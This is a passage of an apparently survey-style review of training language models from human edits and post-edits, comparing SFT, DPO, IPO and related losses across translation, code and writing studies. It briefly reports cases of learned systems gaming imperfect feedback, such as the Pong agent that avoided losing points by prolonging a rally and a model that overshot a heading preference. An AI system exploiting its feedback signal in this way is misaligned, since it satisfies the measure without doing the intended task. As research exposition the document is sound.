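The table compares this method with SFT on the same full corrected texts and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each answer a single score. The last column shows the results when the researchers kept collecting new edits as the model improved.

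| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Edited tokens, fixed data | Edited tokens, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following familiar kinds of instruction | 13% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 97% |
| Following new kinds of instruction | 2% | 5% | 30% | 68% | 34% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 61% | 61% | 60% | 57% | 59% |

The advantage over SFT is much larger than the one Yu and colleagues got from giving corrected words extra weight in short answers. In a long chain of reasoning, a two-token correction makes up a tiny share of the SFT loss, so concentrating training on it should matter more than in a short answer. Yakovleva and colleagues didn't test the edits as pairs, leaving DPO on them for future work.

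#### Do AI revisers make minimal edits?

Edit pairs lose much of their advantage if the reviser changes more than it needs to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, tested for unnecessary changes on 400 short Python functions. They planted one or two small errors in each, so they knew the smallest repair. In one case, a one-line change was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both repairs passed the same tests.

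The researchers measured the share of tokens each model changed beyond the smallest repair. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average share from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's share of excess changes fell from 0.299 to 0.159 at its high reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also asked for minimal changes in 2024, but their revisions still differed from the drafts by more than a thousand characters, so a developer can't rely on the request alone.

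Training can also make a model's revisions smaller. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained with SFT on minimal repairs learned the kinds of error in the training data but did poorly on others. Reinforcement learning worked better. On new kinds of error, the trained model repaired 78% of the functions and changed only 0.05 more than necessary.

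## Translators' post-edits as preference pairs

Translation companies pay people to correct machine translations before publication, so they accumulate many edits without setting out to collect training data. They usually keep the corrected text and discard the machine's version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping both and training on them as edit pairs.

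Berger and colleagues call preferences from post-edits reliable "by construction" because the editor writes the second text to be better than the first. In a ranked pair, both texts already exist when a judge decides which is better, a decision that Kreutzer and colleagues found people make unreliably for translations. A post-editor starts with one text and tries to improve it, so nobody needs to compare the two afterward.

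That shows what the editor intended, but other readers may disagree. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, checked this on a sample of English–German work from the translation company LILT. German speakers who work on language technology scored different versions of 317 segments (a segment is usually a sentence). The final human version scored higher than the machine translation 61% of the time and lower 14% of the time, with the rest tied. It also scored higher than versions post-edited by an AI system 52% of the time and lower 23% of the time.

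Some of these losses may be the judges' fault, since they weren't professional translators and the changes an editor makes to follow a client's style guide can look pointless to an outsider. *QE4PE* (2025), which also used human scores, found that post-editing brought most translations close to the best possible score. Still, if one pair in seven is the wrong way round, post-edits are a good but not perfectly reliable source of preferences.

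### Training on German and Russian post-edits

Berger and colleagues used two public collections of English source texts, each paired with a machine translation and its post-edit. The 7,000 German examples came from Wikipedia, and the 9,290 Russian ones from Microsoft Office. Editors left only 6.4% of the German translations unchanged, compared with 56.7% of the Russian ones.

The researchers trained TowerBase, an open multilingual model, in five ways. One was SFT on the post-edits. Another was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with the loss

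$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

As before, $g$ is the amount by which training has raised a text's log-probability. DPO rewards any widening of the gap in $g$ between the two texts, while IPO sets a target for the gap, here 5, and penalises anything wider. The researchers preferred IPO because the post-edit is always the preferred text, so nothing in DPO would stop the gap from widening. They also tried IPO with an added SFT term, and repeated both preference losses after a first stage of SFT.

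The scores below come from XCOMET-XL, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Higher is better.

| Text or training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations in the data | 92.78 | 93.07 |
| Post-edits in the data | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| TowerBase before training | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| IPO with SFT term | 95.67 | 95.55 |
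| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| SFT, then IPO with SFT term | 95.91 | 95.85 |

IPO alone worked for German but not for Russian. Before training, TowerBase often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. IPO could widen the gap in probability between two Russian translations, but the model was unlikely to write either of them, and the loss did not require either to become more likely.

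IPO could not learn from the unedited translations. When the editor changes nothing, the two texts in the pair are identical, so the gap between them is always zero and the loss stays at 25 whatever the model does. IPO therefore learned from only 4,027 of the Russian triples, while SFT used all 9,290, treating every untouched sentence as a translation that an editor had approved. But the shortage of pairs can't be the main reason IPO failed on its own, because it improved the model when it was run after SFT on the same 4,027 pairs.

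An unchanged sentence is useful as a sign of approval only if editors leave good sentences alone. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52.2% of segments, while language models asked to edit human drafts changed between 87% and 99%. A developer who replaces the human editor with a model may lose almost all of these approvals.

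SFT on the post-edits also raised the probability of the faulty machine translations, even though they were never in the SFT data, because a post-edit shares most of its words with the machine translation. In Russian, the faulty versions gained more than the post-edits did. The table shows how often each model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability than the machine translation on edited test sentences.

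| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then IPO with SFT term | 69.3% | 68.4% |

In German, IPO alone caused likelihood displacement: the post-edits lost some probability along with the machine translations. Running SFT first prevented this. Even the best models ranked the uncorrected translation above the post-edit in about three out of ten pairs.

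The experiment supports keeping the machine translation, but it can't show that training on post-edits works better than training on rankings, because no model was trained on ranked pairs. The gain over SFT in German was also small, at 0.28 points, and no human evaluated the results. A second automatic measure gave a similar order, but such measures can reflect editors' preferences poorly. On LILT's data, Hämmerl and colleagues found that COMETKiwi, a relative of XCOMET, scored the post-edit above the machine translation only 53% of the time. Others have nonetheless adopted the idea, including *CAPO* (2025), which built preference pairs from post-edits in eight language directions.

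### Corrections of an older system

A post-edit corrects the output of a particular translation system, and companies replace their systems faster than they can pay for new post-edits. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had post-edits of older systems' translations but wanted to improve gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger open model from OpenAI. They argue that the old post-edits are worse overall than the new model's translations, although still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

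Part of the researchers' evidence is that editors stay close to the draft they are given. For 24,220 Hindi post-edits, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn the old system's draft and the new model's translation into the post-edit. On average, the old draft needed about 0.43 changes per word and the new translation about 0.52. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the new translation in 23.7%.

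We would expect this from people paid to correct translations rather than redo them, and it doesn't show that the results are worse. The researchers report no direct quality comparison between the post-edits and the new model's translations. Their main evidence that the post-edits are inferior is that the model gained little from imitating them.

#### The loss

The loss uses three translations of each source: the post-edit $y_w$, the old draft $y_l$, and a translation $y_b$ that the new model generated before training.

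$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\tilde r(y_w) - \tilde r(y_l)\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, -g(y_b)\big)$$

$$\tilde r(y) = \beta\,\big[g(y) + \alpha D(y)\big]$$

The first two terms have the form of APO-down, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed for models whose outputs are already better than the preferred outputs in their training data. These terms tend to make both the post-edit and the old draft less likely, but they reduce the draft's likelihood more.

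The $\lambda$ term is an anchor. It is zero as long as the model's own earlier translation is at least as likely as it was before training, and it grows if that translation becomes less likely. This discourages training from lowering the probability of the model's good translations along with that of the other two texts.

The quantity $D(y)$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved at each position in a text:

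$$D(y) = \sum_t \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose training halves the probability of one word in a text from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubles that of another from 0.25 to 0.5. The changes cancel in the text's total log-probability, so $g$ is zero, but $D$ is about 0.27 if only one other word was possible at each position. The researchers included $D$ to stop the model from concentrating its probability on a few words.

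#### Results for Hindi and Turkish

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked translations of 5,000 segments for seven kinds of problem, and the main measure was the share that passed all seven checks. Professional translators applied the same checks to 2,000 of the Hindi segments. The table shows changes in percentage points for Hindi. (Company policy kept the researchers from publishing the pass rates themselves.)

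| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DPO with $D$ | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| APO-down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-down with anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| Full loss | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
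| Full loss, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

In Turkish, training with the full loss raised the score by 4.6 points, and DPO lowered it by 0.2. Translators didn't check the Turkish results. The smaller gain than in Hindi is unsurprising, because the model already followed the Turkish style guide more consistently and had 10,000 post-edits to learn from instead of 24,000. For Hindi, the researchers had also used a language model to select post-edits that modernized the style or fixed the punctuation.

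Dhaipule and colleagues say that all three parts of the loss are necessary, but two of them were enough for half the gain. The researchers tuned β separately for each method but list a single, low learning rate for all of them, so DPO's nearly flat result may only mean that training changed the model too little.

The results also show that old post-edits can be a misleading standard of quality. The BLEU score against the post-edits rose by 8.4 points after SFT and fell by about 1 point after training with the full loss, so a team that relied on BLEU would have chosen SFT.

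### What a worse correction can still teach

Amazon's style guide asks for everyday English loanwords in Hindi instead of formal words derived from Sanskrit. For "enter", the trained model writes *entar*, as the guide requires, while the post-edits use the formal *darj*. The model must therefore have learned more than the editors' word choices. It may have learned the direction of their changes to the drafts and gone further.

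*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. The model had learned to use more headings, but nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

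The loss of accuracy in Hindi looks like a milder case of the same thing. A preference for less formal Hindi doesn't specify how informal a translation should be, and the model simplified some translations too much. The translators traced most of the extra errors to words it had left untranslated.

The effect extends to general quality. Geng and colleagues used preference pairs in which both answers came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT on the better answers lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the preferred answer always came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for preference data built with GPT-4o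 and much larger models.

A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose that a task has one ideal set of parameters, which we can picture as a direction, and that a model's quality is the cosine of the angle between its own direction and the ideal one. Call the quality of the student $\alpha_0$ and that of its two teachers $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, with the first teacher better than the second. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. That difference points partly towards the ideal whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however bad both teachers are. The student can improve if

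$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072, so $\omega$ has to be below 0.09. In a model with very many parameters, unrelated errors hardly line up at all, and the condition usually holds.

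Edit pairs should suit learning from the difference between two versions, since errors the editor missed appear in both and largely cancel. The editor's habits don't cancel, because they appear only in the corrected version. Geng and colleagues suggest making pairs by having people lightly edit weak models' answers, but they didn't test this.

The method's gains were smaller when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the student. Training on two sets of pairs in which both answers came from much stronger models made the student worse. Both answers lost probability during that training, and the researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. At Amazon, Dhaipule and colleagues acknowledge that a post-edit would teach nothing if it were worse than the new model's translation in every respect. If the post-edits are better in every respect, they recommend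 training the model to imitate them rather than using preference pairs.

#### Knowledge that only the editors have

Some corrections contain information that even a better general model would lack. The software company SAP's terminology dictionary lists 27 German translations of the English word "transfer", including *Übergabe* for handing over goods and *Übertragung* for sending data. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 cases in which an editor replaced one valid term in a system's translation with another.

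GPT-4.1 used the editor's term 43.5% of the time. Giving it the dictionary's options for each sentence reduced this to 37.1%, although it then almost always used one of those options. A 7-billion-parameter version of TowerBase reached 53.7% after ordinary training on the post-edits. Further training that combined supervised fine-tuning with a preference loss, each applied both to whole sentences and to the terms alone, raised this to 56.3%.

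The preference loss may have contributed little of that improvement. Continuing with SFT on only the tokens of the correct terms gave 56.1%, but made the translations slightly worse overall. Editors also use different terms, so no model could match them all.

### Judging and correcting

If models come to write better than the people who correct them, ranking might seem safer than correction, since people can often recognise work they couldn't produce. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a method that non-experts could use, for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

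The best example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour. Few people could have controlled the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts is closer to one. In the experiments with hired contractors, a comparison took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

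The researchers compared judging with demonstrating a task and with giving numerical scores, but not with correcting. Correcting takes much less work than demonstrating, because an editor keeps most of the text and replaces only what was wrong.

The argument is also weaker where the flaws are hard to see. In the Everest example, a judge who doesn't know the right year can't reward it, and one who does could correct the error in a few seconds. In such cases, ranking and correcting both depend on noticing the error, which is the hard part. Ranking can even be harder, because the judge has two texts to check.

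#### Rewrites and minimal edits in grammar correction

Ranking has a clearer advantage for qualities that show at a glance, such as fluency. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o corrected learners' sentences twice, once with minimal edits and once by rewriting them to sound natural. Three language models, told to ignore the amount of editing, compared these with other corrections of the same sentences. Among the 2,400 unanimous verdicts in the final data, the rewrites won 69.6% of their comparisons and the minimal edits won 53.8%.

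These figures overstate the difference, because the two kinds of correction were compared against different alternatives. In direct comparisons they were nearly even, with 601 wins for the rewrite and 560 for the minimal edit. Many of the rewrites' other wins came against a third group, fluency edits, which they beat 518 times and lost to 28 times.

People seem to like rewrites more than the AI judges do. Four human annotators preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of the cases where they agreed, but there were apparently only 12 such pairs. Better evidence comes from an existing human ranking of fourteen sets of corrections, which Ryu and colleagues used to test their scoring model. Fluent rewrites by people came first, GPT-3.5's corrections second, and minimal corrections by people fifth.

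Readers can therefore prefer a text that a careful corrector wouldn't have produced, which supports Christiano and colleagues' argument. But the AI judges' verdicts were only weakly related to whether a correction kept the writer's meaning. The winning correction was more fluent in 91% of pairs but more faithful in only 53%. The judges had to pick a winner on every criterion, even when two corrections were equally faithful, which may have been true of many pairs. Even so, a model trained on these verdicts would learn much more about fluency than about preserving meaning. The experiment trained a model to score corrections, so it doesn't show which style would teach a model to write better.

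#### When the model writes better than its editors

People who write less well than a model can still improve its text by correcting its current output. If they replace one wrong term and leave everything else as the model wrote it, the result is better than what either would have written alone. The corrections at Amazon lost this advantage because the surrounding text came from an older system, not because the editors lacked skill, so the results don't show that people can no longer correct good models.

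Comparisons also go out of date. In a test with simulated judges, Christiano and colleagues collected all their feedback at the start of training. The results were poor because the agent later did things that no judge had seen. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

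## Learning from users' own edits

Post-editors are paid to correct a model's output, but many other people correct it so they can send an email or run code. The application's developer can record these edit pairs without hiring anyone. But these users stop editing when the output is good enough for them, which may be well short of the best possible answer.

### Learning from small improvements

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) worked out how much a system can learn from users in this way. In coactive learning, the system gives its best guess, the user returns something slightly better, and the system updates before the next request. In one of their examples, a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, so the user would presumably have preferred the order B, D, A, C. In recorded searches by 16 students, moving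 the clicked pages to the top improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and made it worse for about 10%.

Let $U(x,y)$ be the usefulness of answer $y$ to request $x$. In round $t$ the system answers $y_t$, the user returns $\bar y_t$, and the best possible answer is $y^*_t$. The theory assumes that

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the minimum share of the possible improvement that the user makes. If the answer is worth 60 and the best one 100, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 means the user's version is worth at least 64. The term $\xi_t$ allows for edits that fall short of this, including those that make the answer worse.

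The system describes each answer by a list of features and scores it with a list of weights. After each round, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own answer. Regret is the average shortfall from the best answers, and Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

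Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is the greatest length of a feature list, and $w_*$ is the user's true weights. In the proof, each update moves the weights towards $w_*$ by exactly as much as the user improved the answer. The system always gives the answer it currently scores highest, so an update never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, and the length of the weights can't exceed $2R\sqrt{T}$. This limits how much users can improve the answers in total, and therefore how far the answers can fall short of the best ones.

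The last term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Smaller improvements slow learning but don't prevent it, so the system can approach the best answers without ever seeing one. The term for bad edits is a bigger problem, because it shrinks only if bad edits become rarer or milder. A flawed answer that the user leaves alone also counts as a bad edit here.

This result assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of features. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended it to other kinds of model and compared coactive learning with training on ranked pairs, using DPO for both. For coactive feedback, a better-trained "expert" model wrote several answers, and the researchers chose the one that improved least on the answer from the model being trained. For ranked pairs, the model being trained wrote both answers,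 and the researchers ranked them by the expert's scores. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time after coactive learning and 56% after training on ranked pairs. On requests to a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

The expert wrote its answers from scratch, so the advantage may come from its better writing rather than from editing. In other runs the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of each answer, and the model still improved, but the researchers don't report GPT-4's judgments of those runs. Results were almost as good when many of the pairs marked the worse answer as preferred (over 35% for summaries and over 45% for the assistant by late in training). The two answers in most of those pairs were probably close in quality, since the researchers used a worse answer only when the expert had produced nothing better, and then took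 the best one available.

### Putting a user's taste into words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, learned from edits without retraining the model. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a preference lies behind each user's edits and that a model can describe it in words. Their method, CIPHER, has four steps:

1. When a new document arrives, a program finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five.
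2. The language model merges the descriptions of the user's taste stored with those documents, and writes a draft to match.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed more than a little, the model writes a new description that would explain the edit. Otherwise the program stores the description it has just used.

The user can read the description and correct it, and the developer doesn't have to train and safety-test a separate model for each person.

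In the main test, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. The simulated user wanted a different style for each kind of document, such as playful children's stories for news articles or bullet points for Wikipedia pages. The table gives the total number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
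| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but knowing the user's true preference would have saved far more. For summaries, CIPHER's description of the preference best fit the correct type of document only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One late description for film reviews included "Whimsical Clarity", although the simulated user wanted direct, concise writing.

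The researchers also had three people edit a small set of summaries. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which style to prefer, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can discover a person's own preferences.

### Three training signals from one edit

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues trained the model itself. They point out that one edit can serve three training methods. It provides a target for SFT, an edit pair for DPO, and an edit distance that reinforcement learning can try to reduce. If a user corrects the year in the Everest answer, the edit distance is one token.

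Their ideal model, $\pi_*$, minimises the expected edit cost, with the usual penalty $\beta$ for differing from the starting model. Quality is therefore judged by how much users edit. If no user ever changes the wrong answer "1954", its edit cost is zero and it counts as perfect.

#### An assumption about users

Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. The theory assumes a "balance equation":

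$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model is ten times as likely to write the answer with 1953 as the one with 1954, users must be ten times as likely to change 1954 to 1953 as 1953 to 1954. Edits therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, and answers with lower expected edit costs have higher hidden scores.

Real editing is often one-sided. Someone who deletes every emoji never puts one back, but the equation rules out this behavior if the ideal model has any chance of writing an emoji.

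The theory also assumes that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the best answer. Together, the two assumptions imply that edited texts are closer to the ideal than drafts are:

$$\text{distance(edited texts, ideal)} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\times\,\text{distance(drafts, ideal)}$$

The distance measures how differently two sources distribute probability over possible answers. At most a tenth of the distance remains after editing if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and at most nine tenths if $\gamma$ is 0.1.

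#### What the theory guarantees

SFT imitates the edited texts, so it inherits whatever distance they still have from the ideal. Leaving out constants, the guarantee is that

$$\text{excess cost of SFT} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,D$$

where $D$ is the distance between the starting model and the ideal. More edits reduce $\varepsilon$, but they don't affect the second term. If users habitually fix only part of the problem, SFT learns to write half-fixed answers.

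DPO has no such leftover term, because it requires only that each edit be an improvement. But the number of edits it needs grows with a coverage number, which is large when a model could do well on the recorded pairs and badly on other answers it might write. For example, if all the drafts are formal emails, the edits may be of little use for learning what the user wants in an informal one.

Reinforcement learning on the edit cost has no leftover term either. It suits cases where the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes ideal answers reasonably often.

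These are upper limits on error for training that works as intended, so they don't determine which method will perform best on a given dataset. They also don't account for DPO's practical failures, such as likelihood displacement caused by the optimiser finding a poor solution.

#### Strong and weak users

The experiment used the summaries and emails from Gao and colleagues' work. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen3 32B simulated the user. A strong user edited a draft to satisfy every preference for that kind of document. A weak user edited it to satisfy only some of the preferences, picked at random, for instance making a summary brief without adding the emotion it was supposed to show.

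The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They tested every trained model on 200 documents with a strong user. The table shows the average number of changes per token of the model's response, so lower is better. The columns differ in who supplied the training edits. The researchers did not run the reinforcement-learning method, which they considered hard to implement.

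| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory suggests, SFT on strong users' edits nearly halved the editing of summaries, while SFT on weak users' edits had almost no effect.

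DPO's results are harder to explain. Training on strong users' edits produced worse summaries than no training, while training on weak users' edits, which contain less information, helped a little. The models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition from their answers. The score of 1.08 therefore probably reflects a training failure more than the value of preferences.

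It's also doubtful that DPO really beat SFT on weak users' summaries. SFT's results there had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs, almost twice the gap between the two methods. When the researchers tested the same models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, SFT did marginally better, at 0.77 to DPO's 0.78 (lower is better). DPO did better on emails with both test users, but it did so after training on strong users' edits as well as weak users', so partial editing can't be the whole reason.

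#### Two ways to combine the methods

Early ensembling adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, as Meta did for Llama 3. For summaries, this worked far better than either method alone, perhaps because the SFT term kept the probability of the edited text high. For emails, the combination was no better than DPO alone. The researchers suspect that they gave the SFT term the wrong weight, because they chose the weight by how well the model predicted users' edits rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

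The model also sometimes mixed up the user's preferences. When the simulated user wanted foreshadowing and emojis in a summary of a paper on drug development, the model instead used the question-and-answer style meant for film reviews.

Late ensembling trains the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models separately and chooses between them while people are using the system. In round $t$, a program picks the model with the lowest value of

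$$\bar c - a\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $\bar c$ is that model's average edit cost so far, $N$ is the number of times the program has used it, and $a$ controls how much the program experiments. The subtracted part is larger for models it has seldom tried, so it keeps checking them occasionally.

Misra and colleagues favour late ensembling because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method. But the difference was tiny (0.159, against 0.161 for early ensembling), and late ensembling needed more editing in three of the four columns. Some users also have to correct drafts from the poorer models until the program identifies those models.

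### Are users' edits free?

Misra and colleagues describe edits as "freely generated" data and expect them to be reasonably good, because users need the result. The edits are free for the developer, but users do the work. Users also correct whatever they like, whereas a developer can ask paid annotators to check every sentence.

#### Text that users leave alone

Users may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they missed a problem. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), 17 tutors checked every message that an AI system drafted for pupils learning mathematics. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 messages without changes. A later review of the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten found only five factual errors, but it couldn't find errors in the messages they had sent unchanged. Most tutors said the system's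 most useful feature was letting them help several pupils at once, which may have left them less time to improve adequate messages.

How much people edit also depends on who they are. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers changed AI-written abstracts less than human ones on average, but those with doctorates changed the AI-written ones considerably more. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), learners of English built compositions largely from AI text. The median composition was still 89.5% AI text, with five edits by the student. Learners can't be expected to correct mistakes they don't yet recognize. Habit matters too. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to be more likely to accept new ones.

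Users also have little reason to respond to some kinds of text. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation, even when they like it. Editing probably has a similar bias. Someone who asks a chatbot when Everest was first climbed has no reason to correct the answer on the screen, even if they know it's wrong, but they might correct it if they were using it in a school report.

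One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of corrections that users seldom make. If users correct four fifths of faulty emails and one fifth of faulty reports, each corrected report should count four times as much as a corrected email. This requires estimating how often users correct each kind of text, and it can't help with faults that they never correct. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) adds that training only on the edited tokens can make such imbalances worse.

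#### Text that users abandon

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 pieces of AI-written code that 1,141 programmers had accepted into their work. The programmers abandoned 31% of these pieces within 15 minutes. Removals made up 21% of first edits, and programmers who first adapted the code to their needs often deleted it next.

When a programmer deletes suggested code, SFT has no corrected version to imitate. DPO could treat the deletion as a preference for an empty answer over the code, but the programmer is unlikely to have meant that. Like a low score, a deletion shows that something was wrong but not what. The data doesn't include suggestions that the programmers rejected at the outset.

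Most of the code in Liang and colleagues' data was either kept nearly whole or removed. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) similarly found that programmers who asked ChatGPT to reorganise their code tended to use its suggestions almost unchanged or alter them heavily, and made small changes less often. Minimal edits may therefore be fairly scarce in programming.

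Liang and colleagues' code came from models of 2024 and early 2025, but programmers still discard much of what newer systems write. Liang and colleagues report that programmers kept 44% of the agents' code in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions with coding agents. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians also used few AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they sent.

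#### Edits with reasons the model can't see

Of the tutors' edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. A model could learn from these edits, since the pupil's replies are in the record. Another 19.5% changed the tone or persona, sometimes using knowledge that the model lacked. One tutor liked to greet returning pupils with "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!" A model trained on that edit without a record of earlier sessions might learn to greet new pupils as if it already knew them.

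Programmers' edits mix corrections with new work. In Liang and colleagues' data, 56% of the recorded changes altered what the code did, for example by adding a function. Programmers may have made these changes because the AI's code was wrong, or because they had moved on to the next task. Only 14% improved the code's quality, such as by fixing a syntax error, and 10% adjusted details like names and values.

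Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a programmer's final version of the code from the AI's original and the programmer's first change. On 15 problems written for the test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. In 71% of the leading models' errors, the model had undone the programmer's change and restored the original code. Training smaller models on real edits made their predictions more accurate, but helped least with edits that changed what the code did, which were the most common kind.

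#### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these experiments worked from a list of preferences that the researchers had given them. They never deleted a draft in frustration or drew on a private conversation, as real users might. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which played the users, changed drafts that already matched the user's preferences, so they added a step in which it first assessed whether any change was needed.

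Even Misra and colleagues' weak user was more helpful than many real people would be. It ignored preferences at random, so each preference would still appear many times over thousands of edits, and a model could infer the full list. Real users are likely to keep overlooking the same things, such as errors they can't recognise or don't think worth fixing. If no one corrects a particular fault, neither SFT nor DPO can learn about it from the edits, however many there are.

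The experiments also tested style, so they can't show whether users' edits would make a model more accurate. Misra and colleagues call for a study with people. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides some evidence from real users, using feedback from the follow-up messages that people sent to chatbots. These messages aren't edits, but developers can collect them just as cheaply. Training on what people said about an answer, and not just on whether they liked it, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

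## Timed comparisons of ranking, highlighting and editing

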